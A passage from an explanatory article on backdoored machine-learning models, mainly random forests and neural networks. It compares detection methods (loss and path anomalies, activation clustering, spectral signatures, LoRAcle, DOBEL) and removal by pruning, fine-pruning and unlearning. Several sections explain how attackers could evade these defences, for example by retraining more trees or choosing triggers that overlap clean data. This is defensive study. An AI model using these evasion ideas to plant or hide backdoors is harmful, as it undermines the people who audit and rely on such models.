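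After retraining, anomaly detection can miss the same flower. In the retrained Iris tree described earlier, a setosa with petals 1.4 cm long and an altered petal width of 0.7 cm reaches the leaf for petals more than 0.65 cm and at most 1.65 cm wide, and at most 4.95 cm long. Most real versicolors also reach that leaf. The tree has learned such a broad rule that the altered flower's path is normal for a versicolor.

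### What the attacker can change

Both scores depend on how many trees the attacker changes. The table shows what happens to the altered setosa in a forest of 100 trees, assuming that the unchanged trees all vote setosa. The last column also assumes that the retrained trees all resemble the one above.

| Trees changed | Loss | Similarity, edited trees | Similarity, retrained trees |
|---|---|---|---|
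| 51 | 0.49 | at most 0.49 | about 0.51 or more |
| 75 | 0.25 | at most 0.25 | about 0.75 or more |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | about 1 |

Huang and colleagues expect attackers to change a model as little as possible, to save effort and stay hidden. But an attacker who knows that the defender measures loss can change more trees. If the attacker edits the trees directly, changing more of them makes the input easier to detect by its paths, so a defender who uses both detectors is hard to evade. If the attacker retrains the model instead, both scores can become normal.

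Every tree is also retrained when an outsider plants examples in the shared dataset. Khan and Abusaqer's forest gave the planted label to every image with the patch, so most of its trees had probably learned to link the two. The defender may also mistake the outsider's examples for trusted data. The closest match to an input that satisfies the rule would then be a planted example, and the input would pass as normal.

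A backdoor can make a model unusually certain. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, describes an image detector based on this effect. The detector blends an incoming image with others and measures the entropy of the classifier's predictions. If a trigger controls the decision, the label hardly changes from blend to blend, so the entropy is low. The method did well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the trigger was a conspicuous black pattern.

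Blending is less suitable for a rule about exact values in a table. Averaging a petal width of 0.7 with one of 1.5 gives 1.1, which no longer satisfies the Iris rule.

### Results on forests

Huang and colleagues compared clean test inputs with rule-satisfying ones. The true positive rate is the share of rule-satisfying inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs flagged. Lowering the threshold for suspicion raises both. A ROC curve plots one rate against the other at every threshold, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the detector's performance. The AUC equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen rule-satisfying input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

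Both detectors had "very high AUC values", which Huang and colleagues take as confirming their conjecture. The result shows that the detectors can separate the two groups of inputs, but it is weaker evidence that they respond to the embedding, because random rules produce strange inputs. A flower with a petal width of 0.7 resembles nothing in the Iris table and might be hard to classify even with a forest that lacks the rule. Huang and colleagues do not report running the same inputs through the original forest and comparing the scores, which would be necessary to measure the effect of the embedding.

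The test set also includes inputs whose classification the rule doesn't change. Nearly every tree may have classified a versicolor correctly even without the rule, so when its two measurements are changed to the rule's values, its loss is low and the loss detector misses it. The miss does no harm because the label is right, but it counts against the detector. For the inputs that matter to an attacker, the detection rate may therefore be higher than in the published curves.

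An attacker would also choose a rule more carefully than a random generator does. A rule that combines individually common values in a slightly unusual way would produce less conspicuous inputs. But real examples may contradict such a rule, as they probably did in the Tabdoor attack on Adult Census Income.

### What the defender needs

Huang and colleagues note that the defender needs access to the whole structure of the model. Activation similarity requires every path through every tree, but model loss requires only the votes, which some software reports as a share for each label. A customer who sends inputs to a remote service and gets back a single label can use neither method.

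Model loss also needs some clean inputs to set a sensible threshold, and activation similarity needs a clean training set. Huang and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable because neither of their embedding methods changes the shared dataset. A customer who supplied the data to a dishonest training service would still have a clean copy.

Activation similarity runs quickly on an ordinary computer. For an MNIST image labelled 8, it compares the image's paths in 200 trees with those of roughly 6,000 training images, which takes about 1.2 million simple comparisons.

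### False alarms

A high AUC does not make a detector useful in practice, because hardly any inputs use the rule. Suppose that one input in 10,000 does, and that a detector catches every one of them but also flags 1 per cent of clean inputs. Among a million inputs, it would flag all 100 that use the rule and 9,999 that don't, which is about 100 false alarms for every correct one.

In general, if a share b of inputs use the rule, the true positive rate is t and the false positive rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

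bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

If one input in 10,000 uses the embedded rule, and a detector flags all of those inputs and 1 per cent of clean ones, just under 1 per cent of the inputs it flags use the rule. For half of the flagged inputs to use the rule, the detector would have to flag only 0.01 per cent of clean inputs.

A high AUC can hide this problem. If a detector ranks 2 per cent of clean inputs as more suspicious than every input that satisfies the rule, and the other 98 per cent as less suspicious, its AUC is 0.98. But any threshold low enough to catch a single use of the rule also flags that 2 per cent, giving about 200 false alarms for each hit.

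Small test sets can't show whether a detector has a low enough false-alarm rate. Iris has 38 test flowers, so one false alarm is a rate of 2.6 per cent. Even if a detector flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as 7.6 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 10,000 clean test inputs, as for MNIST and Sensorless, the upper limit after no false alarms would be 0.03 per cent, or about three false alarms for each hit.

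Many false alarms come from inputs that are unusual for other reasons. A new version of an office program may produce network traffic unlike any training example, and a patient may have a rare combination of symptoms. Huang and colleagues point out that although inputs that use a rule are outliers, other inputs can be outliers too. The detector also reacts to legitimate rules. If a doctor had added a rule for a rare disease to a majority of the trees, the records of patients it was meant to help could make the trees disagree, just as the altered setosa does.

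Requiring both detectors to flag an input would reduce the number of alarms. If each flagged 1 per cent of clean inputs and their mistakes were independent, both would flag only 0.01 per cent. But an unusual patient is likely to have both a divided vote and unfamiliar paths, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the defender does with flagged inputs. An analyst can't investigate 10,000 flagged connections a day to find 100 attacks, but a program could pass them to a second classifier trained on trusted data. An attacker who uses a rule repeatedly also produces a group of flagged inputs with the same feature values, and Huang and colleagues start from flagged inputs to recover the rule.

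### Training data, inputs and whole models

Defenders can look for anomalies in three places, and each requires different access:

| What the defender examines | What the defender needs | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | The dataset that may contain planted examples | Someone may have planted this example |
| Inputs in use | The model's votes, paths or other responses, and usually some clean data | Someone may be using a rule now |
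| The whole model | The model, and sometimes a small clean dataset | The model may contain a backdoor |

A method for one of these tasks may not help with another. For example, screening the shared training data would miss rules embedded by either of Huang and colleagues' methods. Screening inputs can reveal a rule embedded by any route, but only once someone uses it, and by then an attacker may already have got past an intrusion detector. Testing the whole model could give a warning before anyone relies on it.

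Huang and colleagues adapted their detectors from research on neural networks. Activation similarity is based on activation clustering, and model loss comes from work on differential privacy. Both earlier methods screen training examples, whereas Huang and colleagues screen the inputs a model receives while in use.

### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

A neural network passes an input through several layers of calculations. The numbers that a layer produces are its activations, and those of the last layer before the answer summarise what the network has found in the input. In 2018, Bryant Chen and others used these last-layer activations to find planted examples. They reasoned that a network recognises a real 8 by its two loops but labels a 3 with a white patch as an 8 because of the patch, so the two images should produce different activations even though they get the same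 label.

Activation clustering first trains a network on the suspect data. For each label, it collects the activations of all training examples with that label, reduces them to a few dimensions and divides them into two groups. The groups should be fairly even in size in a clean class, because no real boundary separates the examples. If the class contains planted examples, most of them may fall into the smaller group, which the defender can then remove before retraining the network.

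Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry introduced in the same year, use the same kind of internal numbers but give each example a score instead of dividing a class in two. Let R(x) be the list of activations for example x and μ the average list for its label. The method finds the direction v in which the examples of that label vary most and computes

score(x) = (v · (R(x) − μ))²

A high score means that the example lies far from the average in that direction. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains.

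The method works only if the planted examples are numerous and distinctive enough to determine v. If they make up a share p of the label's examples and their average differs from the clean average by a distance d, the difference adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance in that direction. With p = 0.2 this is 0.16d², but with p = 0.01 it is only 0.0099d². Natural differences between the clean examples may then add more variance than this, in which case v will point towards something harmless, such as the thickness of the pen strokes.

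The defender also has to decide how many examples to remove. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* criticises a defence of this type because it sets its threshold by assuming a limit on the number of planted examples, which a real defender does not know. The review adds that some triggers may not shift the averages much.

### Loss and differential privacy

In 2019, Du, Jia and Song proposed finding planted examples by their loss. A neural network's loss on an example measures how badly its answer fits the example's label. A network normally learns planted examples well, so their loss is low and they look ordinary. Du and colleagues changed the training to prevent this.

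They used differential privacy, a technique for keeping a model from revealing personal data. It limits how much any one example can influence the model, usually by capping each example's effect on a training step and adding random noise. A training algorithm T is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

Pr[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ eᵃ · Pr[T(D′) ∈ S] + b

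where a and b are small numbers. Under such a limit, a model still learns patterns that thousands of examples share, but it learns rare ones poorly. If the planted examples are rare, they keep a high loss, and the defender can pick them out.

The guarantee weakens as the number of planted examples grows. When b is zero, k planted examples can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to eᵏᵃ. If a is 1, that factor is about 2.7 for one example and about 148 for five. This is only an upper limit, so detection may still work when the guarantee is weak. Legitimate but rare examples also keep a high loss, so they cause the same false alarms as before.

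Huang and colleagues borrow the idea that a model fits a planted rule less well than ordinary data, but they do not train their forests with differential privacy. In their version, the fit is poor because the attacker chooses to change only a majority of the trees. An attacker can choose differently, whereas a defender who controls the training can always add the noise that differential privacy uses.

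### How the early methods have fared

Activation clustering and spectral signatures are still common baselines, but newer results give little reason to rely on them alone. When Khaddaj and colleagues tested activation clustering on CIFAR-10, removing the images it flagged hardly weakened attacks that used false labels.

Arazzi and Nocera (2026) point out in *LoRA as Oracle* that in some tests where spectral signatures and activation clustering appear to succeed, a defender could find the attacker's target label by counting how often each label appears. If an attacker alters 20 per cent of the images in a dataset with ten equally common labels and gives them all the same label, that label's share rises from 10 to 28 per cent. Arazzi and Nocera report that neither method identifies the target label better than counting does under these conditions.

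Counting labels is less likely to reveal the attack when there are fewer planted examples. If the attacker alters 1 per cent of the images, the target label's share rises only to 10.9 per cent. That rise would still be visible in CIFAR-10, where every label has exactly the same number of training images, but not in most real data tables, where some labels are naturally more common than others.

Arazzi and Nocera leave both methods out of their main comparison because their auditor has no access to the training data. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no access to it either, and so can't use the early methods.

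### Judging a whole neural network

A defender who lacks the training set can look for signs of a backdoor only in the model itself. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* describes early methods that search for a small pattern that can change the labels of many images from one class to another. If such a pattern exists for one pair of classes but not for others, it may be a trigger. The search fails when a trigger covers the whole image.

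Arazzi and Nocera instead measure how easily a network can be pushed towards each label. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, the weight matrix W. Their method, LoRAcle, leaves W fixed and trains a small addition to it, called a low-rank adapter:

ΔW = BA

B and A are narrow matrices, so the adapter has far fewer numbers than W. For each label, LoRAcle trains one adapter on clean examples of that label and another on artificial inputs generated from the model. It then measures the adapter's relative size, or energy, and its alignment with the existing weights:

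energy = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

alignment = (W · ΔW) / (‖W‖ ‖ΔW‖)

A backdoor gives the network a shortcut to its target label, so an adapter for that label should need only a small change (low energy) in much the same direction as the existing weights (high alignment). LoRAcle standardises both measures across the labels, subtracts energy from alignment and picks the label with the highest result. It returns a single label if the two adapters point to the same one, and a small group of candidates if they disagree.

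The main tests used four image datasets, four types of network and three kinds of trigger, with 20 per cent of the training images altered. The table shows how often each method ranked the true target label first or among the first three:

| Method | Ranked first (%) | In first three (%) | Needs clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAcle | 86.7 | 94.3 | Yes |
| MM-BD | 80.0 | 91.1 | No |
| K-Arm | 79.6 | 88.2 | Yes |
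| Neural Cleanse | 35.1 | 43.2 | Yes |

Neural Cleanse is one of the early methods that search for a small pattern, and it does poorly on triggers that slightly warp the whole image. LoRAcle's lead over MM-BD is uncertain. The standard errors are 1.7 and 4.2 points, so the difference of 6.7 points is only about one and a half times its standard error. LoRAcle is more consistent, however, because its worst result for any combination of network and dataset was 66.7 per cent, while on one combination MM-BD never found the target.

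Ranking the labels of a model that is known to have a backdoor is easier than deciding whether it has one. Arazzi and Nocera therefore ran LoRAcle on 48 clean models. It committed to a target label on 25 per cent of them, and on 41.7 per cent of those with only ten labels. The next table shows how often the two adapters agreed on CIFAR-10 models with a backdoor, and how often the named labels included the true target:

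| Images altered (%) | Adapters agree (%) | Correct when they agree (%) | Average number of labels named | Target among them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 45 | 3.08 | 42 |
| 5 | 58 | 79 | 2.29 | 79 |
| 10 | 54 | 85 | 2.54 | 83 |
| 20 | 78 | 97 | 1.83 | 96 |

With 1 per cent of the images altered, the adapters agree on 46 per cent of the models, hardly more often than on clean ten-label models. The named labels include the target 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 31 per cent for three of the ten labels picked at random. The test covered only 24 models, so this difference could be chance. Low alteration rates matter because they are often enough for an attack. In *CatBack*, altering 1 per cent of the rows gave success rates above 90 per cent on XGBoost.

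LoRAcle also did poorly against Narcissus, an attack whose planted images keep their correct labels. On three of the four types of network, neither adapter identified the target. On a larger dataset with 200 labels, the usual scoring rule ranked the targets of two models 180th and 132nd. After Arazzi and Nocera used larger adapters and changed how the rule treats energy, the targets ranked first and second. Someone auditing an unknown model could not have told from the ranking that the original settings had failed.

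If backdoors are rare, false alarms would far outnumber correct detections. Suppose that one model in 100 has a backdoor, and that LoRAcle selects a label on 70 per cent of backdoored models, as it did in one of the tests at the 20 per cent rate, and on 25 per cent of clean ones. There would be about 35 false alarms for each correct detection. Arazzi and Nocera limit the harm from false alarms by repairing the flagged model with another small adapter instead of discarding it. In the 12 false alarms in their test, the repair lowered clean accuracy by an average of 2.7 points and never by more than 4.7.

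### Judging a whole ensemble

LoRAcle cannot examine a random forest, which has no weight matrices. *DOBEL* (2025), from Seoul National University of Science and Technology, presents a method for ensembles that mainly targets backdoors created by triggers in the training data. The method uses specially constructed test ensembles and the magnitudes of feature vectors to distinguish harmless models from malicious ones. It does not need the original training data, which may be confidential.

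DOBEL identified backdoored ensembles with 98.9 per cent accuracy and took 0.024 milliseconds to check an ensemble of 50 models. That speed would help someone who screens many models, but accuracy alone does not determine the number of false alarms. If half of the test ensembles were clean and all the errors were false alarms, the false positive rate would be 2.2 per cent. If one ensemble in 100 had a backdoor, that rate would produce about two false alarms for each backdoored ensemble detected.

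The result also does not show that DOBEL would find a rule embedded by tree editing, which leaves no trigger in the training data. Testing DOBEL on Huang and colleagues' edited forests would settle this, and such forests are easy to produce with their published program.

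## Whether pruning removes an embedded rule

A defender can prune a model without first proving that it has a backdoor. Pruning removes the parts of a model that contribute little on trusted data, which should include an embedded rule because few ordinary inputs satisfy it. Two studies tested this on forests and reached opposite results. Pruning left the rules of Huang and colleagues almost intact. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) used it to remove a backdoor almost completely on one dataset and by about 70 per cent on another.

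### Collapsing branches that do not help

Huang and colleagues used reduced error pruning, a standard way to simplify trees that fit their training data too closely. It requires clean validation examples that were not used in training. For each internal node, the algorithm tries replacing the node and everything below it with a single leaf that has the most common label at that node. It keeps the replacement if accuracy on the validation examples does not fall.

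They divided each dataset into training, validation and test examples in the ratio 3:1:1 and pruned every tree in the forest. The table shows rule accuracy in per cent. The baseline is the rule accuracy of forests with no embedded rule. Both methods had reached 100 per cent before pruning.

| Dataset | Trees | Baseline | Example-based, pruned | Tree-editing, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 50 | 36.4 | 95.6 | 100 |
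| Breast Cancer | 200 | 47.5 | 99.1 | 100 |
| Cod-RNA | 100 | 30.5 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST | 200 | 9.6 | 94.8 | 100 |
| Sensorless | 200 | 9.2 | 88.6 | 100 |
| Malware | 300 | 56.2 | 100 | 100 |

Pruning had no effect on rules embedded by tree editing. It weakened rules embedded in other ways most on the Sensorless dataset, where the rule still worked for almost nine inputs in ten.

Clean accuracy was higher than in the earlier experiments, which Huang and colleagues attribute to pruning. But on Cod-RNA it rose from 96.1 to 100 per cent, too large a gain for pruning alone to explain, so the experiments probably differed in some other way. Huang and colleagues also do not report how many branches the algorithm removed, and if it removed few, this was a weak test of whether pruning removes an embedded rule.

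### Why an edit high in the tree survives

Suppose someone edits the Iris tree at its setosa leaf, with a band of 0.01 cm on either side of 0.7:

```
petal length ≤ 2.6?
  yes → petal width ≤ 0.69?
          yes → setosa
          no  → petal width ≤ 0.71?
                  yes → versicolor   (planted leaf)
                  no  → setosa
  no  → rest of the tree
```

All the real flowers that reach the first petal-width test are setosas, so pruning can replace both tests with a single setosa leaf without misclassifying any of them. This removes the planted leaf.

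Now suppose that the same two tests stand at the top of the tree:

```
petal width ≤ 0.69?
  yes → original tree
  no  → petal width ≤ 0.71?
          yes → versicolor   (planted leaf)
          no  → original tree (second copy)
```

To remove the planted leaf, the pruning algorithm would have to replace everything below the second test with one label. But every real versicolor and virginica passes through that test, and the second copy of the tree, below it, separates the two species. A single label would misclassify about half of them, so the algorithm keeps the branch even though the planted test is useless on clean data.

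The published procedure would not allow a test to be planted at the root of the Iris tree, but a test planted anywhere above branches that the tree needs is equally protected from pruning. This fits what Huang and colleagues expected, which was that insertions above the leaves would survive pruning better than insertions at the leaves.

That makes their result on Iris puzzling. In the Iris tree they print, the published procedure can insert tests at only two leaves. Pruning should remove those tests, yet rule accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Their program may insert tests higher in the tree than the procedure allows, as the small number of insertions in the MNIST trees also suggested. Or it may leave in place branches that no validation example reaches.

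The protection also depends on the pruning method. Some methods can replace a test with one of the branches below it, instead of with a leaf. Such a method could replace the test "petal width ≤ 0.71" with the second copy of the tree, which would remove the planted leaf without losing accuracy.

### Why retraining gives weaker protection

A rule can partly survive pruning, as in the retrained Iris tree. The tree's root test, petal width ≤ 0.65, separates the setosas from the added examples and from all other real flowers. Pruning has to keep this test, so a setosa with an altered petal width of 0.7 still gets the label versicolor.

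Lower down, among flowers with petals longer than 4.95 cm, the tree tests whether petal width is at most 1.05. Only an added example passes that test. Replacing the test with a virginica leaf does not reduce accuracy on clean data, and the tree then labels an altered virginica with long petals correctly again. Pruning therefore removes the rule where a split serves only the added examples, but not where the retrained tree would need the split even without them.

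Because a forest decides by majority vote, removing the rule from a few trees can change its answer. If 51 of 100 trees carry the rule and the others vote against it, pruning has to remove the rule from only two. An attacker who expects pruning could retrain more than a bare majority of the trees.

### Removing the leaves that clean data use least

Bachl and colleagues at the Vienna University of Technology studied the case where a security company sells a trained intrusion detector with a backdoor in it. They used two public datasets of network traffic, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS-2017, each with more than two million flows. A flow is a series of packets from one exchange between computers.

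The trigger was a slight variation in the packets' time-to-live value, a counter that limits how many routers a packet can pass through. The value normally stays the same throughout a flow. Only 7 flows in UNSW-NB15 and 965 in CIC-IDS-2017 showed any variation. The researchers altered training data so that the model would treat attack traffic with varying values as normal. The forests, with 100 trees each, had a rule accuracy of 100 per cent, and a clean accuracy of 99.0 per cent on UNSW-NB15 and 99.7 per cent on CIC-IDS-2017.

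Their defence counts how many clean validation flows end at each leaf and removes the least-used leaves first. They tried three variants:

1. Rank all leaves by use.
2. Rank only the leaves labelled "normal", because an attacker wants malicious traffic to pass as normal.
3. Do the same, but use depth to decide between leaves with equal use. Planted behaviour probably needs fewer tests than ordinary traffic, so its leaves should lie nearer the root.

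On UNSW-NB15, rule accuracy fell to nearly zero once the third variant had removed enough leaves. Clean accuracy was still well above 99 per cent with 90 per cent of the leaves gone. Considering only "normal" leaves helped a great deal on this dataset but not on CIC-IDS-2017. Taking depth into account removed the backdoor much earlier in the pruning.

The validation set was a quarter the size of the training set, but a hundredth of it was enough. That is probably still a few thousand flows, far more than the 30 or so validation flowers available in Iris.

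On CIC-IDS-2017, about 30 per cent of the flows with the trigger still got past the detector after pruning. Bachl and colleagues attribute this to ordinary flows with varying time-to-live values. If some of these flows reach the planted leaves, the leaves no longer look unused.

### Plotting the effect of one feature

Bachl and colleagues also looked for the backdoor with partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average answer changes with one feature. For feature i and value w,

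PDPᵢ(w) = the average of f(x) over the data, after setting feature i of every x to w

where f(x) is the model's estimate of the probability that x is an attack. In a neural network trained on CIC-IDS-2017, this average dropped sharply at certain low values of time-to-live variation. Nothing about network traffic explains such a drop, so an expert who saw it would suspect a backdoor.

The retrained Iris tree would be detectable in the same way. Setting every flower's petal width to the same value and raising that value step by step would make the share classified as versicolor jump from 0 to 100 per cent at 0.65 cm.

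Changing one feature while leaving the others alone can create impossible inputs, and the model's outputs on them mean little. Accumulated local effects plots reduce this problem by using only examples where the feature is already close to w. The researchers used the ten closest examples for each point.

The plots also showed that the models relied on the average time-to-live value, although nobody had planted that pattern. It arose because the datasets were made with different values in attack and normal traffic. An attacker could still exploit it, so the finding was useful, but it was not evidence of tampering. A plot of one feature can also miss a rule that needs several conditions at once, because few of the averaged inputs meet the other conditions.

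### Why the two studies disagree

| | Huang and colleagues | Bachl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning criterion | Collapse a branch if clean accuracy does not fall | Remove the leaves that clean data use least |
| Planting method | Editing or retraining a majority of the trees | Altering the training data |
| Trigger | Random values from each feature's range | Variation that clean traffic almost never shows |
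| Rule accuracy after pruning | 88.6 to 100 per cent | Near 0 on one dataset, about 30 per cent on the other |

The criterion for choosing which leaves to prune probably matters most. In the second diagram above, no real flower reaches the planted leaf, so pruning the least-used leaves first would make it one of the first removed. Removing a leaf sends its inputs down the neighbouring branch, so the useful branches below the planted test would not protect the planted leaf. Huang and colleagues cite the Vienna study for its attack but do not report testing its pruning method on their own forests. Such a test would show whether tree editing resists pruning in general or only reduced error pruning.

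Even then, removing the planted leaf would not always restore the right answer. In the second copy of the Iris tree, the leaf for short petals is also unused, because no real setosa has petals wider than 0.71 cm. If pruning removed that leaf too, the tree would still classify an altered setosa as versicolor.

The planting method affects which leaves pruning can remove. When an attacker alters training data, the tree may use one split for both the rule and ordinary inputs, as in the retrained Iris tree. The trees were unlikely to do this with the Vienna trigger, because the variation separates hardly any clean flows from others.

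Overlap between the trigger and clean data explains the remaining difference between the two traffic datasets. The 965 flows are about 0.04 per cent of CIC-IDS-2017, yet pruning left almost a third of the backdoor working. An attacker could therefore choose a trigger that occasionally occurs in ordinary data, but the overlap helps the attacker only if few of the real examples contradict the rule.

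A defender also has to decide when to stop pruning. The researchers knew the trigger, so they could measure the fall in rule accuracy, but a defender can measure only clean accuracy. Pruning until clean accuracy starts to drop is reasonable, but it also removes leaves for rare legitimate cases. For example, if a doctor had added a rule for a disease that no validation patient has, its leaves would look as useless as those of an attacker's rule.

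Bachl and colleagues recommend that anyone who supplies a tree or forest include a validation set. This helps the customer if the supplier unknowingly used poisoned data. But a dishonest supplier could add a few flows with the trigger to that set so that the planted leaves look used. To guard against this, the customer needs validation data from another source.

There is little other evidence on trees. Calzavara and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had done little work on poisoning attacks on decision trees or on defences against such attacks.

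### Fine-pruning in neural networks

The idea of removing unused parts came from work on neural networks. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tested it in *Fine-Pruning* (2018) on networks for recognising faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. Earlier research had found that triggers activate neurons whose output is zero on clean inputs. The defence runs clean data through the network and removes neurons in order of average activation, starting with the lowest.

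Pruning typically happens in three phases. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean inputs nor the trigger, so nothing changes. The next respond only to the trigger, and the attack stops working. The last respond to clean inputs, and clean accuracy falls. Stopping the pruning once clean accuracy had fallen by 4 per cent reduced the attack's success rate from 99 to 0 per cent in face recognition, from 77 to 13 per cent in speech recognition and from 98 to 35 per cent in traffic-sign recognition.

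Liu and colleagues then showed that an attacker who expects pruning can make the same neurons handle both clean inputs and the trigger. On the face network, the attack's success fell only after pruning had reduced accuracy on clean inputs to below 23 per cent.

Fine-tuning, or training the network a little further on clean data, has the opposite weakness. Training changes only the weights of neurons that some input activates, so it leaves dormant ones as they were. Fine-pruning does both: it first removes the dormant neurons and then retrains the rest. The table shows attack success in per cent:

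| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | Expects pruning | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Speech | Expects pruning | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Expects pruning | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Fine-pruning never lowered accuracy on clean inputs by more than 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, which makes it harder to defend against. Liu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, the usual type for images at the time, and did not guarantee that fine-pruning would stop a better attack.

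Pruning did not remove the backdoor from neural networks with five fully connected layers of 512 neurons each, which Bachl and colleagues trained on network traffic. It only lowered accuracy on clean data, whether they pruned the first layer, the last layer or all of them. The result was the same when they ranked neurons by how often they were active instead of how strongly, and when they planted the opposite backdoor, which made normal traffic look like an attack.

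The researchers then measured how closely each neuron's activity followed the presence of the trigger. If some neurons served only the backdoor, the correlations should have been close to 0 or 1, but many lay in between. Most neurons apparently handled inputs both with and without the trigger, although nobody had designed the attack to resist pruning.

Fine-tuning lowered rule accuracy only a little, and took longer than training a new network. The researchers also tried many combinations of fine-tuning and pruning, but only pruning part of the first layer visibly lowered rule accuracy, mainly on CIC-IDS-2017. They think this worked because the trigger was so simple.

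### Newer results on neural networks

Pruning is still an unreliable defence against backdoors in neural networks. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of existing pruning methods as inconsistent and often brittle, and notes that fine-tuning has generally done better. But fine-tuning loses more of its effectiveness than pruning does when clean data are scarce. It also often fails to restore the correct label, so the model may stop giving an image with the trigger the attacker's label but still give it a wrong one.

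Their own method assumes that most of a network serves both clean inputs and the backdoor. It learns two numbers for each channel, a group of neurons that detects one pattern. In simplified form, a is 1 if pruning should keep the channel and 0 if not, and s is 1 if the channel is shared. Two masks then determine which channels stay:

mask = a + s(1 − a)

inverse mask = (1 − a) + sa

The ordinary mask and the inverse mask both keep shared channels, but every other channel is kept by only one of them. The method uses the inverse mask to search for changes to clean images that act like a trigger, then adjusts the ordinary mask until those changes have no effect. Dunnett and colleagues report that the method beat earlier pruning methods, was competitive with the best fine-tuning methods, and was particularly good at restoring correct labels.

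Simpler pruning still fails against some attacks. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested it on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate by brief pulses, after backdooring them with planted examples that kept their correct labels. The researchers removed the least active neurons from one layer until clean accuracy had fallen by four points. Attack success did not change in three of the tests and fell in the others. The two largest drops, of 25 and 28 points, had standard errors of 14 and 27, so they may be due to chance.

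According to *Temporal Poisoning*, pruning failed because an attacker who changes only the data cannot assign the trigger to unused neurons, so the network learns it with neurons that also do normal work. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the attacks that Liu and colleagues first defeated by pruning also came from altered training data. The correct labels or the kind of trigger may matter more. The experiment left out fine-pruning's retraining step, so it does not show that the full method would fail. *ToxScreen* (2026) found that the effect of pruning on language models depended on the type of backdoor.

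### Deleting the planted examples

A defender who knows which training examples are bad can use a more direct remedy called unlearning, which changes a trained model to resemble one trained without those examples. The obvious way is to delete them and retrain, but *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (Lin, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method for boosted trees.

Boosted trees choose splits by a gain that depends on sums over the training examples. If G is the sum of the first derivatives of the model's error for the examples at a node, and H the sum of the second derivatives, then

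gain = G_L² / H_L + G_R² / H_R − G² / H

where L and R stand for the left and right branches. The program stores these sums during training. To delete an example, it subtracts that example's share and checks whether each split is still among the best candidates. It keeps the split if so and otherwise regrows the branch below it, and finally it updates the values at the leaves.

Lin and colleagues tested deletion with a backdoor that set a few features to fixed values, which is a rule of the general form. They trained boosted trees on clean data, added examples with the trigger, and then deleted them again. The table shows rule accuracy in per cent:

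| Dataset | Before planting | After planting | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optdigits | 8.9 | 100 | 9.7 |
| Pendigits | 4.0 | 100 | 5.6 |
| Letter | 1.4 | 100 | 3.5 |
| Covtype | 47.8 | 100 | 51.7 |

Deleting the examples almost eliminated the backdoor and changed clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The high figures for Covtype reflect its high baseline. The rise of one to four points over the original model may come from a shortcut that keeps splits that are good but no longer the best.

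Pruning needs only clean data, whereas unlearning needs a list of the planted examples. Lin and colleagues had that list because they had planted the examples. A real defender would have to get it from a detector, and a detector that misses some examples may leave the backdoor in place. If an attacker altered 500 training images and a detector found 90 per cent of them, 50 would remain. About 50 were enough to plant the glasses trigger in the face-recognition networks described earlier. Deleting every suspicious example avoids this problem but also removes clean ones.

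The trainer must also have used a program that stores the sums, so a customer who receives an ordinary XGBoost model cannot use this method. Storing the sums takes more memory. On the largest dataset, with 5.5 million training examples, the program used about 24 gigabytes, compared with 7.5 for XGBoost. Deleting 1 per cent of those examples took 81 seconds, compared with 177 seconds to train a new model with the same program, so retraining is a practical alternative when there is a lot to delete.

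Lin and colleagues warn that targeted additions and deletions create new vulnerabilities. For instance, an attacker who could request deletions might remove the real examples that contradict a planted rule.

Unlearning does not work against tree editing, because tree editing adds no examples to unlearn. Unlearning could in principle undo the method that adds training examples, but only the dishonest trainer has those examples.

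## Whether an embedded rule can be read out of the model

Extraction recovers an embedded rule as a list of features, values and a label, whereas pruning and unlearning can weaken the rule without revealing it. With that list, the owner of an intrusion detector could block matching traffic and search old logs for earlier uses of the rule. Huang and colleagues extract rules with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which searches for values that meet a set of logical and arithmetic constraints or proves that none exist.

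### The shortest rule that forces a label

The exact version of the method looks for the smallest set of features that can force a label. For a label y and a set of features G, it asks whether there are values bᵢ for which

(fᵢ ∈ [bᵢ − ε, bᵢ + ε] for every feature i in G) ⇒ y

holds whatever values the other features take. The search starts with single features. If no single feature can force a label, it moves on to pairs, then to sets of three, and so on.

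Huang and colleagues write out the constraints for the retrained Iris tree, allowing at most two features and setting ε to 0.0001. The tree is small enough to solve by hand. Three ranges of a single feature force a label:

| Petal width (cm) | Forced label | Where the tree learned it |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.65 | setosa | Real flowers |
| above 0.65, up to 1.05 | versicolor | Added examples |
| above 1.55, up to 1.65 | versicolor | Real flowers |

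The solver could return a value from any of these ranges. The rule in the first row is genuine and accurately describes all 50 real setosas, but the solver's answer doesn't distinguish it from the planted rule in the second row. The solver also returns an answer for a tree that nobody has tampered with. In the original Iris tree, a petal length of up to 2.6 cm forces the label setosa.

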